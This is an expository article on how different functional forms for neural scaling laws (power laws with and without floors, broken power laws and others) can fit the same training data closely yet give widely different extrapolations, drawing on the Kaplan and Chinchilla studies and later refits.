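# When competing functional forms fit machine learning data equally well but extrapolate differently

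## What a functional form is and how two of them can share the same data

A functional form is a type of formula, such as a straight line or a power law, whose constants have not yet been chosen. Machine learning researchers fit these formulas to measurements of the systems they build, then use them to predict how a system will behave when it is larger, trains for longer or learns from more data. The best-known examples are neural scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, its training data and its computing budget. Such predictions are useful because the larger system often does not exist yet and would be expensive to build. But they depend on which functional form is used, because two forms can fit all the existing measurements equally well and still give different predictions beyond them.

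The scale variable, x, is the quantity on the horizontal axis. It may be the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a model, the amount of training data, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (compute), or the date. The variable on the vertical axis, y, is often a loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better. Fitting a formula means choosing its constants so that the curve runs as close as possible to the measured points. A point's residual is the vertical difference between it and the curve, and fitting procedures usually minimise the sum of the squared residuals or something similar. The fitting range is the range of x that the points cover, and a prediction outside it is an extrapolation.

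*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends inspecting the residuals as well as the fitted constants. For example, if the points lie above the fitted curve at both ends and below it in the middle, the formula is probably missing something.

### The main forms

Five forms come up again and again.

| Form | Formula | Where it is a straight line | Far beyond the data |
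|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = b·x^(-c) | both axes logarithmic | falls towards zero, by the same factor for every tenfold rise in x |
| Power law plus floor | y = a + b·x^(-c) | both axes logarithmic, after subtracting a | levels off at a |
| Exponential | y = b·e^(kx) | only the y axis logarithmic | k below zero: soon almost zero; k above zero: doubles at equal intervals without end |
| Sigmoid (logistic) | y = L / (1 + e^(-k(x-m))) | nowhere, though its early part is nearly straight with only y logarithmic | levels off at the ceiling L |
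| Broken power law, one break | y = a + b·x^(-c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁·f) | both axes logarithmic, in two pieces, when a is zero | follows the last slope, or levels off at a |

On linear axes, a power law drops steeply and then ever more slowly, so it appears to level off even though it has no floor above zero. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = b·x^(-c) gives log y = log b − c·log x, a straight line with slope −c. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^(-c), which is 0.79 when c = 0.1, at every scale. Adding a floor a makes little difference while the falling term is much larger than a, but as that term shrinks, the line on logarithmic axes bends towards the horizontal. A floor is natural where the data contain real randomness, since no model, however large, can predict the result of a fair coin toss.

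An exponential changes by a fixed factor each time x increases by a fixed amount, whereas a power law changes by a fixed factor each time x is multiplied by a fixed amount. A falling exponential therefore gets close to its floor far sooner, and measurements can often rule it out. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language-model-style networks on text and on random walks, then fitted the loss with a power law plus floor and with an exponential plus floor, a + b·e^(-cx). The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller when dataset size varied, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, when model size varied. Functional forms that curve more gently than an exponential are harder to distinguish from a power law.

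A sigmoid is a harder case because it is almost an exponential well below its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper. When the sigmoid has climbed to a tenth of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11% higher. At the inflection point, halfway up, the exponential is twice as high. A series that ends early therefore holds little information about the ceiling. Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the axes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that some formulas have one on logarithmic axes but not on linear axes. A plain power law has no inflection point on either.

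The broken power law is the most flexible of the five forms, and Caballero and colleagues wrote out its general version. The constant c₀ gives the slope of the first segment, d gives the location of the break, c₁ gives the change in slope there, and f sets the sharpness of the turn, with smaller values making it sharper. Each additional break multiplies the falling term by another bracket and adds three constants. The formula is a power law plus floor when it has no breaks. As Caballero and colleagues note, it can fit any smooth curve in one variable if it has enough breaks, so a close fit is weak evidence for this form.

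### Two curves that agree up to 100

Suppose someone has measured a loss y for x from 1 to 100. Form A is a power law, y = x^(-0.1). Form B is a power law plus a floor, y = 0.2 + 0.8·x^(-0.134).

| x | Form A | Form B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.788 | −0.8% |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.632 | +0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.517 | +3% |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.433 | +9% |
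| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.326 | +30% |

The curves for forms A and B differ by at most 0.9% inside the fitting range and cross at about x = 88. Raising form B by 0.4% throughout would reduce the largest gap to about 0.5%. On log-log axes, form A is a straight line and form B is nearly straight. Form B's slope changes from −0.107 at x = 1 to −0.092 at x = 100, a bend that few people would notice in a plot.

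If form B is true and each measurement has an independent random error of 1%, a standard significance test needs about fifty measurements, spread evenly along the logarithmic axis, for a 50% chance of detecting the floor from that bend. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Those that reported the number of points per fit used anywhere from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than fifty.

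At x = 1,000,000, form A predicts y = 0.25 and form B predicts 0.33. This disagreement is already large, but it is larger still when we ask how much x is needed to reach a target y. Form A reaches y = 0.3 at about x = 170,000, while form B reaches it at about 5.5 million, 32 times as much. Both curves are so flat that a small difference in y corresponds to a large difference in x. With an exponent of 0.1, lowering y by 1% takes roughly 10% more x. For a target of 0.19, form A requires an x of about 16 million, while form B never reaches the target because its floor is 0.2.

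### Forms, constants and the treatment of error

Forecasts from the same dataset can differ because researchers chose different functional forms, used different constants in the same form, or treated the variable or the error differently.

In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven dataset sizes that doubled from 2,500 materials to 160,000. They compared a power law, a power law plus floor and two broken power laws. A criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of constants favoured a broken power law. In the network with the sharpest contrast, the exponent rose from 0.15 to 0.42 at a break near 52,000 materials. Ten times more data cuts the loss by 29% at the lower exponent and by 62% at the higher one. Extrapolating a single power law from the results up to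 40,000 materials would therefore have badly underestimated the value of more data. However, only two of the seven dataset sizes lie beyond the break. All three network variants tested show a similar steepening, which is some support for the break, although they all trained on the same seven subsets.

Even after a researcher has settled on one form, a wide range of constants can fit the data. Form A is a power law plus floor with a floor of zero, and a whole family of curves lies between A and B. For instance, a curve with a floor of 0.1 and an exponent of 0.115 stays within 0.5% of form A up to x = 100. The floor and the exponent trade off against each other, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent. The floor is then not identifiable, meaning that it can vary widely with little change in the fit. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational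 Discovery* (2026) reports an example from programs that discover rules in toy systems. When runs ended before growth had levelled off, the fitted levelling constant for the arithmetic system averaged −0.006 with a standard deviation of 0.022. This is indistinguishable from zero, so the levelling formula had effectively become a power law.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this freedom can matter. Standard software starts from many initial guesses, improves each one and returns the single best result. Their algorithm instead divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could have, and discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit. The remaining boxes contain all the near-equal fits, meaning those whose error on the data is almost as low as the best fit's. The range of their extrapolations is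 the prediction envelope. On one synthetic dataset, two fits of the same form, differing only in their constants, both had errors within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Because the data were artificial, this figure shows that a disagreement this large is possible but doesn't estimate its usual size.

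The treatment of error is easier to overlook. Many researchers take logarithms of everything and draw the best straight line, because that is simple. It changes which errors count. Under ordinary squared error, a miss of 0.01 weighs the same whether the loss is 1 or 0.1; after taking logarithms, the miss at 0.1 weighs about ninety times as much. Li and colleagues advise against the shortcut for this reason and found it very common. It also leaves no room for a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its real size, and form B behaves in the same way: a straight line through its values at x = 10,000 and x = 1,000,000 gives an exponent of 0.062, when the constant in the formula is 0.134. (Researchers can keep the floor in the formula and still compare the logarithm of the prediction with the logarithm of the measurement. That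 is standard practice, and it avoids the second problem but not the first.)

Researchers must also choose how to define the scale variable, since "model size" may or may not include embedding parameters, which turn words into numbers. When Li and colleagues refitted one published dataset without these parameters, the resulting law differed substantially, and the difference grew at large scales. Changing the error measure mattered less than many of the other choices they tried, but the recommended model sizes still varied widely.

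### Why the data never pick out one curve

The same problem arises outside machine learning, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Philosophers of science call the general problem contrastive underdetermination, meaning that the evidence for one theory may support others equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes choices left open only by the evidence available now from choices left open by all possible evidence. The choice between forms A and B is of the first, milder kind, because a few good measurements at x = 1,000,000 would rule one of them out.

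In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, Forster and Sober (1994) argued against the traditional view of curve fitting, which holds that the data cannot help choose a form and that prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory must settle the matter. They drew on a 1973 result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike for estimating from the data how accurately each form will predict. The resulting Akaike information criterion (AIC) takes the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the best curve of a given form, and subtracts one for each adjustable constant. Adding a floor to a form adds one constant, so it improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one.

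There is disagreement about how large the penalty for each constant should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), an alternative to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), sets it at half the natural logarithm of the number of data points, or 2.3 for a hundred points. The choice of criterion can change which form ranks best. Across 213 short runs in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, a power law was the best form in 16% of runs by AIC and 22% by BIC, while a stretched exponential (an exponential with x raised to a power) was best in 49% by AIC and 41% by BIC.

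Simplicity doesn't show that a floor is absent either. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws a higher prior probability. Karl Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". Likewise, form A is a power law with a floor of zero, so it cannot be more probable than the whole family of power laws with a floor. One reply is to count only values above zero as floors, which removes the contradiction but doesn't settle how probable a floor was to begin with.

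AIC is also limited for forecasting, because it estimates accuracy on new points of the same kind as the old ones, and an extrapolation concerns points of another kind. A power law with a perfectly sharp break at x = 150 fits measurements from 1 to 100 exactly as well as form A does, and a criterion computed from those measurements can penalize it only for its extra constants. Extending the measurements to 1,000 would reveal that break, but not one at 1,500. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate.

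## Goodness of fit: training-loss curves that several formulas match

Researchers have developed scaling laws for language models more often than for any other kind of system, according to a review of over 50 studies by Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that follows. Two laws for this loss, from 2020 and 2022, each closely matched the measurements they were based on but implied very different answers about how large a model to train. Other researchers have since traced the causes of the disagreement, so it is a good case for seeing what a close fit can settle.

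### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, related the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

The four constants N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D come from the fit. With unlimited data the formula becomes a plain power law in N, and with unlimited parameters, one in D. It has no constant term, so the predicted loss goes to zero as N and D both grow.

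Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a sum instead:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, which reflects the unpredictability of text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on finite data.

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model trains on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split, α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β, from which N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The floor E doesn't appear because it is the same for every split. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) studies a formula halfway between the two, L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, and the same rule holds for it. A floor, or an exponent around the whole sum, can therefore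 affect the split only indirectly, by changing the fitted constants.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. For ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a model about 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times more data, whereas an exponent of 0.5 gives 3.2 times more of each. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens. This was strong evidence for the newer advice, but it came from training a model at a larger budget than any in the fit, not from comparing how well the curves fitted.

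The two groups also disagreed about how fast the loss itself falls. Kaplan and colleagues found that L falls as C^(-0.057), while the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues imply that L − E falls as C^(-0.155). Much of this gap comes from the floor, E. On logarithmic axes, the slope of a curve with a floor is its exponent multiplied by (L − E)/L. With E = 1.69 and a loss of 3, that is 0.067, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.057. But a straight line with a slope of 0.067 doesn't flatten near the floor, and if extended from a loss of 3, it passes below 1.69 after about 4,800 times more compute.

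### Where the disagreement came from

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked at how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which are a negligible share of a large model. But Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters, and many of the models in Kaplan's 2020 study were smaller than that.

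To see how much this mattered, Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's formula was exactly right and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range. They then removed the embedding parameters from the count and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they put into the formula. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For these same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

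In the artificial curves, the formula without a floor fits well over the 2020 size range if compute excludes embeddings, but the formula with a floor fits better if compute includes them. Pearce and Song speculate that this is why Kaplan and colleagues chose the simpler formula.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the 2020 set-up and then correct it step by step. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text. R² measures how close the fit is, and 1 is a perfect fit.

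| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

The output layer turns a model's internal state into predictions. Ignoring it understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) gradually rises. In the 2020 set-up, warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train for longer than they otherwise should have to get past it. The same set-up processed about half a million tokens per adjustment, which left the small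 models with only a few hundred adjustments. Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction later in training, as the explanation, but it turned out to matter little.

(The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. They got to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens per adjustment.)

Every row of the table fits the same form, a power law in compute, so the form cannot explain why the exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.497. Correcting the counting is the largest single step, although the corrections build on one another and applying them in a different order might change how much each contributes. Pearce and Song attribute a larger share to counting, partly because they were explaining an exponent of 0.73 rather than 0.88. The gap in the split between parameters and data therefore came mostly from counting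 and training set-up, and the missing floor also contributed to the gap in the loss itself.

What I find most striking in the table is the last column.

All five fits have an R² above 0.99, so R² did not reveal that flaws in the set-up had affected four of the exponents. The largest budget in the fits was about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, and Chinchilla used 23,000 times more. When the fits are extrapolated over that range, the difference between exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 changes the implied model size by a factor of about 30.

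### The same formula with new constants

Hoffmann and colleagues got the lowest of their three exponents, 0.46, by fitting their formula directly to the losses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the 400 or more runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They excluded five runs with very little data per parameter, which the formula fits badly, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

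| Constant | Original | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Two mistakes explain why the published constants fit poorly. Most of the problem was rounding: the 2022 paper gave β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and so stopped before reaching the best constants. The early stop also produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

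Fit within the measured range can settle this question. Even without the rounding, the original constants have a log-likelihood of 838 on the reconstructed data, against 880 for the refit. Both versions have five constants, so the comparison needs no penalty for complexity, and a gap of 42 overwhelmingly favors the refit. The difference is still hard to see in a plot, because the residuals of the two versions look much alike.

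For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.53. At Chinchilla's compute budget, however, the original constants imply a best size of about 41 billion parameters, and the refitted ones imply about 73 billion. The refitted estimate is close to the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues chose based on their other two methods.

A formula can fit the data well and still leave the best ratio of tokens to parameters uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their own fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at budgets of 10^26 operations or more. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) perturbed the 2022 analysis in several ways and found that its advice on splitting compute between parameters and tokens held up. The advice can be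 robust even if the constants are not, because quite different values of A, B and E can lead to a similar split.

### How far apart equally good fits can be

Mlodozeniec and Frei studied this remaining freedom. They used only Hoffmann's formula on real data, so the disagreements they found there are all within one functional form.

The fitting loss, the usual measure of error for this formula, is the average of a contribution from each run. For each run, z is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. If z is between −0.001 and 0.001, the run contributes z²/2. Otherwise, it contributes 0.001 × (|z| − 0.0005), which grows linearly with |z| rather than with its square, so a single odd run has less influence. The standard procedure used 3,125 starting guesses here.

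Mlodozeniec and Frei applied this procedure to four published datasets: 123 of the Chinchilla runs, 133 runs behind Meta's Llama 3 models, 149 runs from Apple researchers, and 81 runs from the open project Delphi. For each dataset, they recorded the fitting loss that the standard procedure reached. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest or lowest prediction at 300 times the largest compute in the data, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these extremes by a factor of 14 on one dataset and as much as 146 on another.

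Part of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and many other fits can match one that is far from the best. On the Llama 3 data, starting from 32 guesses gave a better result than starting from 3,125. The range of 14 to 146 therefore describes the ambiguity of the standard procedure, and the ambiguity of the data may be smaller. But the search for extremes was local and may have missed even wider disagreements.

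To separate the two problems, one has to know the lowest possible fitting loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei find it with the box search mentioned earlier, a method called branch and bound. A box is a range of values for each constant, and the steps are:

1. Rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises every prediction. The floor E already behaves this way. Each falling term gets two new constants: its value at the smallest scale in the data, and e^(-α) in place of α.
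2. Take a box and calculate the predictions at its lowest and highest corners. Every curve in the box lies between these two.
3. Compare each measurement with that interval. If it lies outside, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer edge. Suppose the first measured loss is 1.0. If E is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the falling term starts between 0.8 and 0.9, every curve starts at 1.1 or higher, so none can come closer than 0.1.
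4. Combine these unavoidable misses into a lower bound on the fitting loss for the whole box. Discard the box if the bound is worse than the best fit found so far.
5. Otherwise cut the box in half along its widest side and repeat, always taking the box with the lowest bound next. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound that remains.

This guarantees that no much better fit exists within the allowed ranges of the constants. A variant finds the edges of the prediction envelope by starting with the boxes that have the most extreme predictions at the target scale and stopping at the first one in which every curve is a near-equal fit. This took less than a minute per edge for a formula with three constants. Hoffmann's formula has five constants and required too much computation at useful tolerances, so the results on real data rely on local search.

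The synthetic example with the 74.6-fold disagreement uses the three-constant version, a power law in compute alone plus a constant floor. Poor optimization does not explain the disagreement, because both fits are provably within 1% of the lowest fitting loss. At 3 × 10^23 operations, predictions from all fits within that 1% range from 0.120 to 0.239.

The correct answer is outside the prediction envelope. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the ten data points, with 2% noise, from a broken power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33. That law gives a loss of about 0.045 at the target, so every near-equal fit predicts 2.7 to 5.3 times the correct loss. A power law plus floor can imitate a drop in the exponent only by raising its floor, and that floor keeps flattening the fitted curve long after the real one has become a straight line on log-log axes. A prediction envelope covers only the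 uncertainty about the constants of one form, so it can miss the correct answer entirely if that form is wrong.

However, the reported fitting loss implies that the best curve misses the ten points by about 6% on average, while 2% noise alone would cause average misses of about 1.6%. Someone who had measured the noise by repeating a few runs could have rejected the form without any larger runs. If the best fit is poor, the fact that another curve fits almost as well is only weak evidence for that curve.

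The choice of runs also affects how ambiguous a fit is. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter and α and β are equal. Then A/N^α and B/D^β shrink in proportion as models grow, and the data determine only their sum. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that Kaplan's formula has a similar problem when all runs share one tokens-per-parameter ratio. It also reports that in 183 of 900 fits of that formula, the software adjusted only the exponents and left N_c and D_c practically at their starting guesses, so the fitted values of those two constants were not measurements.

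### What the fit statistics measure

Sengupta and colleagues describe goodness-of-fit statistics as the usual way to validate a fitted scaling law. Four are common.

| Score | How it works | Penalty for an extra constant |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 minus the ratio of squared residuals to squared deviations from the mean | None |
| AIC | Log-likelihood minus a penalty | Fixed |
| BIC | The same, with a different penalty | Grows with the number of points |
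| Leave-one-out | Remove a point, refit, predict it, and repeat for every point | Indirect: a form that bends to follow noise predicts the missing point badly |

R² is the easiest measure of fit to misread because it compares the residuals with the overall spread of the data. A steadily falling loss has a large spread, so almost any smooth falling curve gets a high R². For example, the earlier form B (a power law plus a floor) has an R² of 0.998 on eleven points generated by form A (a power law) and spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis from x = 1 to 100. At x = 1,000,000, however, form B is 30% higher than form A.

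AIC, BIC and leave-one-out scores guard against needless constants, but the limit already noted for AIC applies to all four, since they use errors only at points already measured. Leave-one-out tests prediction only a short way beyond the data. If ten runs are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, removing the largest one tests a prediction 2.8 times beyond the rest, while removing any of the eight in the middle tests only interpolation. Neither tests a forecast 300 times beyond the data.

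Videau and colleagues' results show that a formula's R² within the fitted range can be a poor guide to its error outside it. On their own grid of 134 runs, Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.992, and their version with an extra exponent k had 0.998. On three much larger runs, Hoffmann's formula had an average error of 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for theirs. On another group's grid, the gap in R² was half as large (0.995 against 0.998), but the gap in error on seven larger runs almost vanished (2.5% against 2.3%). A third formula, Farseer, had the lowest R² on the first grid, 0.967, yet its error on the three large runs was 4.0%, lower than Hoffmann's. With only three large runs, the ranking of the formulas is less certain than the general point.

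Where a formula misses can be more informative than its overall score. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for N and D, so it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues estimated this effect directly from the measurements and found that, in most cases, extra data helps larger models more. Accordingly, Hoffmann's formula is accurate in the middle of the grid but errs in opposite directions towards its corners, where models have unusually much or little data for their size. This is good evidence against a plain sum within the fitting range, but it doesn't establish that the new formula holds far outside that range, where the choice between formulas matters. At the compute of the largest current models, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100.

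When several formulas score almost equally well, researchers often choose between them on other grounds. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) studied how loss depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number in a model. It compared six functional forms by their R² on held-out points.

| Effect of low precision in the formula | R² | Constants fitted |
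|---|---|---|
| Like having fewer parameters and less data, separately | 0.84 | 4 |
| Like having fewer parameters | 0.82 | 3 |
| Like having fewer parameters and less data, tied together | 0.79 | 3 |
| Multiplies the loss term for parameters by a power law | 0.75 | 2 |
| Like having less data | 0.74 | 3 |
| Adds a separate power-law term | 0.71 | 2 |

Kumar and colleagues chose the form with 0.82 over the one with 0.84 because it is simpler and easier to interpret. They acknowledged that several of the forms are reasonable, and noted that other scaling-law papers, including Kaplan and colleagues', had made similar choices based on interpretability. Interpretability is a sensible reason to choose a working formula, but it is not evidence about what happens at larger scales.

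How much the choice of form matters depends on the question. Suppose training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens times bits. Under each of the top two forms, the best precision doesn't change with the compute budget, though the two forms may give different numbers of bits. Under the form that adds a separate power-law term, the best number of bits keeps rising with compute, so precision should be increased along with parameters and data.

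## Held-out tests: formulas scored on larger runs than they were fitted to

Predicting new results is a harder test of a formula than closely fitting existing ones. Researchers fit each candidate to the smaller runs only, then compare its predictions with the results of larger runs, called held-out points. This resembles real forecasting, so it can expose a formula that fits the smaller runs well but predicts larger ones poorly. The test is more convincing when the held-out runs are much larger than the fitted ones and when nobody could have adjusted the formula after seeing them.

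In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by their extrapolation error. In one example, they fitted a power law plus floor to an image classifier's error rate, using measurements up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly overlapped in this range. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the same ambiguity within one form for language models. The curve with an exponent of 0.24 fit the measurements best, but the curve with an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error rate between one and two billion examples.

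### Four forms and a benchmark

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four forms, which later papers also call M1 to M4. Here a is the floor and y₀ is the error of random guessing.

| Form | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b·x^(-c) | Power law throughout |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(-c) | Power law that levels off at a |
| M3 | y = b·(1/x + g)^c | Power law until x is near 1/g, then levels off at b·g^c |
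| M4 | (y − a)/(y₀ − y)^s = b·x^(-c) | Starts near y₀, falls, then levels off at a |

M2 and M3 both have a floor. In M2, the distance to the floor shrinks as x^(-c), which is slow when c is small. In M3, it eventually shrinks as 1/x for any c, so the curve flattens much sooner. M4 adds a slow start, whose length depends on s, and becomes M2 when s is zero.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues made the case for M4 by training a simple classifier on random points with 20% of the labels flipped, so no classifier could have an error below 0.2. With little data, the classifier did hardly better than guessing. With more data it improved quickly, and then its error approached 0.2 as a power law. M2 extrapolated well only when they discarded the early measurements, while M4 extrapolated well even when they kept them all.

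Their benchmark has 72 image tasks, which combine six networks, four sets of test images and three settings for the number of labelled examples. It also has five translation tasks, five language-modelling tasks and ten tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tests. For each task they fitted the forms to the lower half of the scale range and scored them on the upper half, so no held-out point is more than twice the largest scale allowed in the fit. The score is the root mean squared difference between the logarithms of prediction and measurement, and a score of 0.01 means an error of about 1%.

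M4 was the best form on more than 70% of the image tasks. In translation, M1 had errors of 0.17 to 0.26, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for M4, although each curve had just one held-out point. M4 nearly tied with M2 in language modelling and tied with M3 on BIG-Bench. The translation results are good evidence that those curves level off, because even M2 had errors far below M1's, but they are weaker evidence about how the curves do so.

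### The broken power law

Caballero and colleagues entered their broken power law in the same benchmark. With n breaks it is

y = a + b·x^(-c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(-cᵢ·fᵢ), for i from 1 to n.

The constants have the same roles as in the one-break version from the opening section. When x is far below dᵢ, the bracket for that break is close to 1 and has little effect. When x is far above dᵢ, the bracket raised to its outer exponent is about (x/dᵢ)^(-cᵢ), so the exponent of the whole curve has risen by cᵢ. The constant fᵢ controls how quickly the exponent changes. With fᵢ = 1, 9% of the change is complete at a tenth of dᵢ and 91% at ten times dᵢ. With fᵢ = 0.2, 3% is complete at half of dᵢ and 97% at twice dᵢ.

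A negative cᵢ flattens the curve or makes it rise, so the formula can describe double descent, in which a model's error falls, rises and falls again as scale increases. M1 to M4 can't describe this pattern because their curves can move in only one direction.

The broken power law gave the best extrapolation on 50 of the 72 image tasks (69%), followed by M4 with 10, M3 with 7, M2 with 3 and M1 with 2. It was also best on 15 of the 20 language tasks (75%). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues supplied the scores for M1 to M4, so Caballero and colleagues are unlikely to have put the older forms at a disadvantage. Some of its wins were large. For one network tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the broken power law's extrapolation error was 0.007, compared with 0.031 for M4 and 0.127 for M2.

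Simpler forms won on other tasks, sometimes by a wide margin:

| Task | Best simpler form | Its error | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 images, 25-shot, smaller MLP-Mixer | M1, M2 and M3 (tied) | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 10-shot, smaller BiT network | M2 and M4 (tied) | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet, 25-shot, smaller BiT network | M3 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 |
| Unit conversion, 1-shot | M3 | 0.0015 | 0.0107 |

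Caballero and colleagues suggest that the results on Caltech101 were poor because the fitted points ended near or before a break and were too few to distinguish a break from noise. This is plausible, but they judged it by eye while looking at the held-out points, which a forecaster would not have.

The count of wins also overstates the broken power law's advantage. Across all 72 reported image results, its mean error is 0.032, about a quarter lower than M4's 0.042. The 72 results are not independent trials, since they all come from the same six networks.

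### Scores from another group

In each of these two papers, the newly proposed form performed best. A comparison run by someone else is a fairer check. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran one while testing their own method in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They added 24 curves from small language models, 192 from ColPret (a collection of training curves from many language models) and 16 with double descent.

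| Method | Images (72 curves) | Language (44) | ColPret (192) | Double descent (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| M2 | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| M3 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| M4 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Lee and colleagues' network | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

The broken power law's lead over M4 on images has almost disappeared. It is the worst of the five formulas on ColPret and easily the best on double descent, as expected of a formula whose curve can turn upwards.

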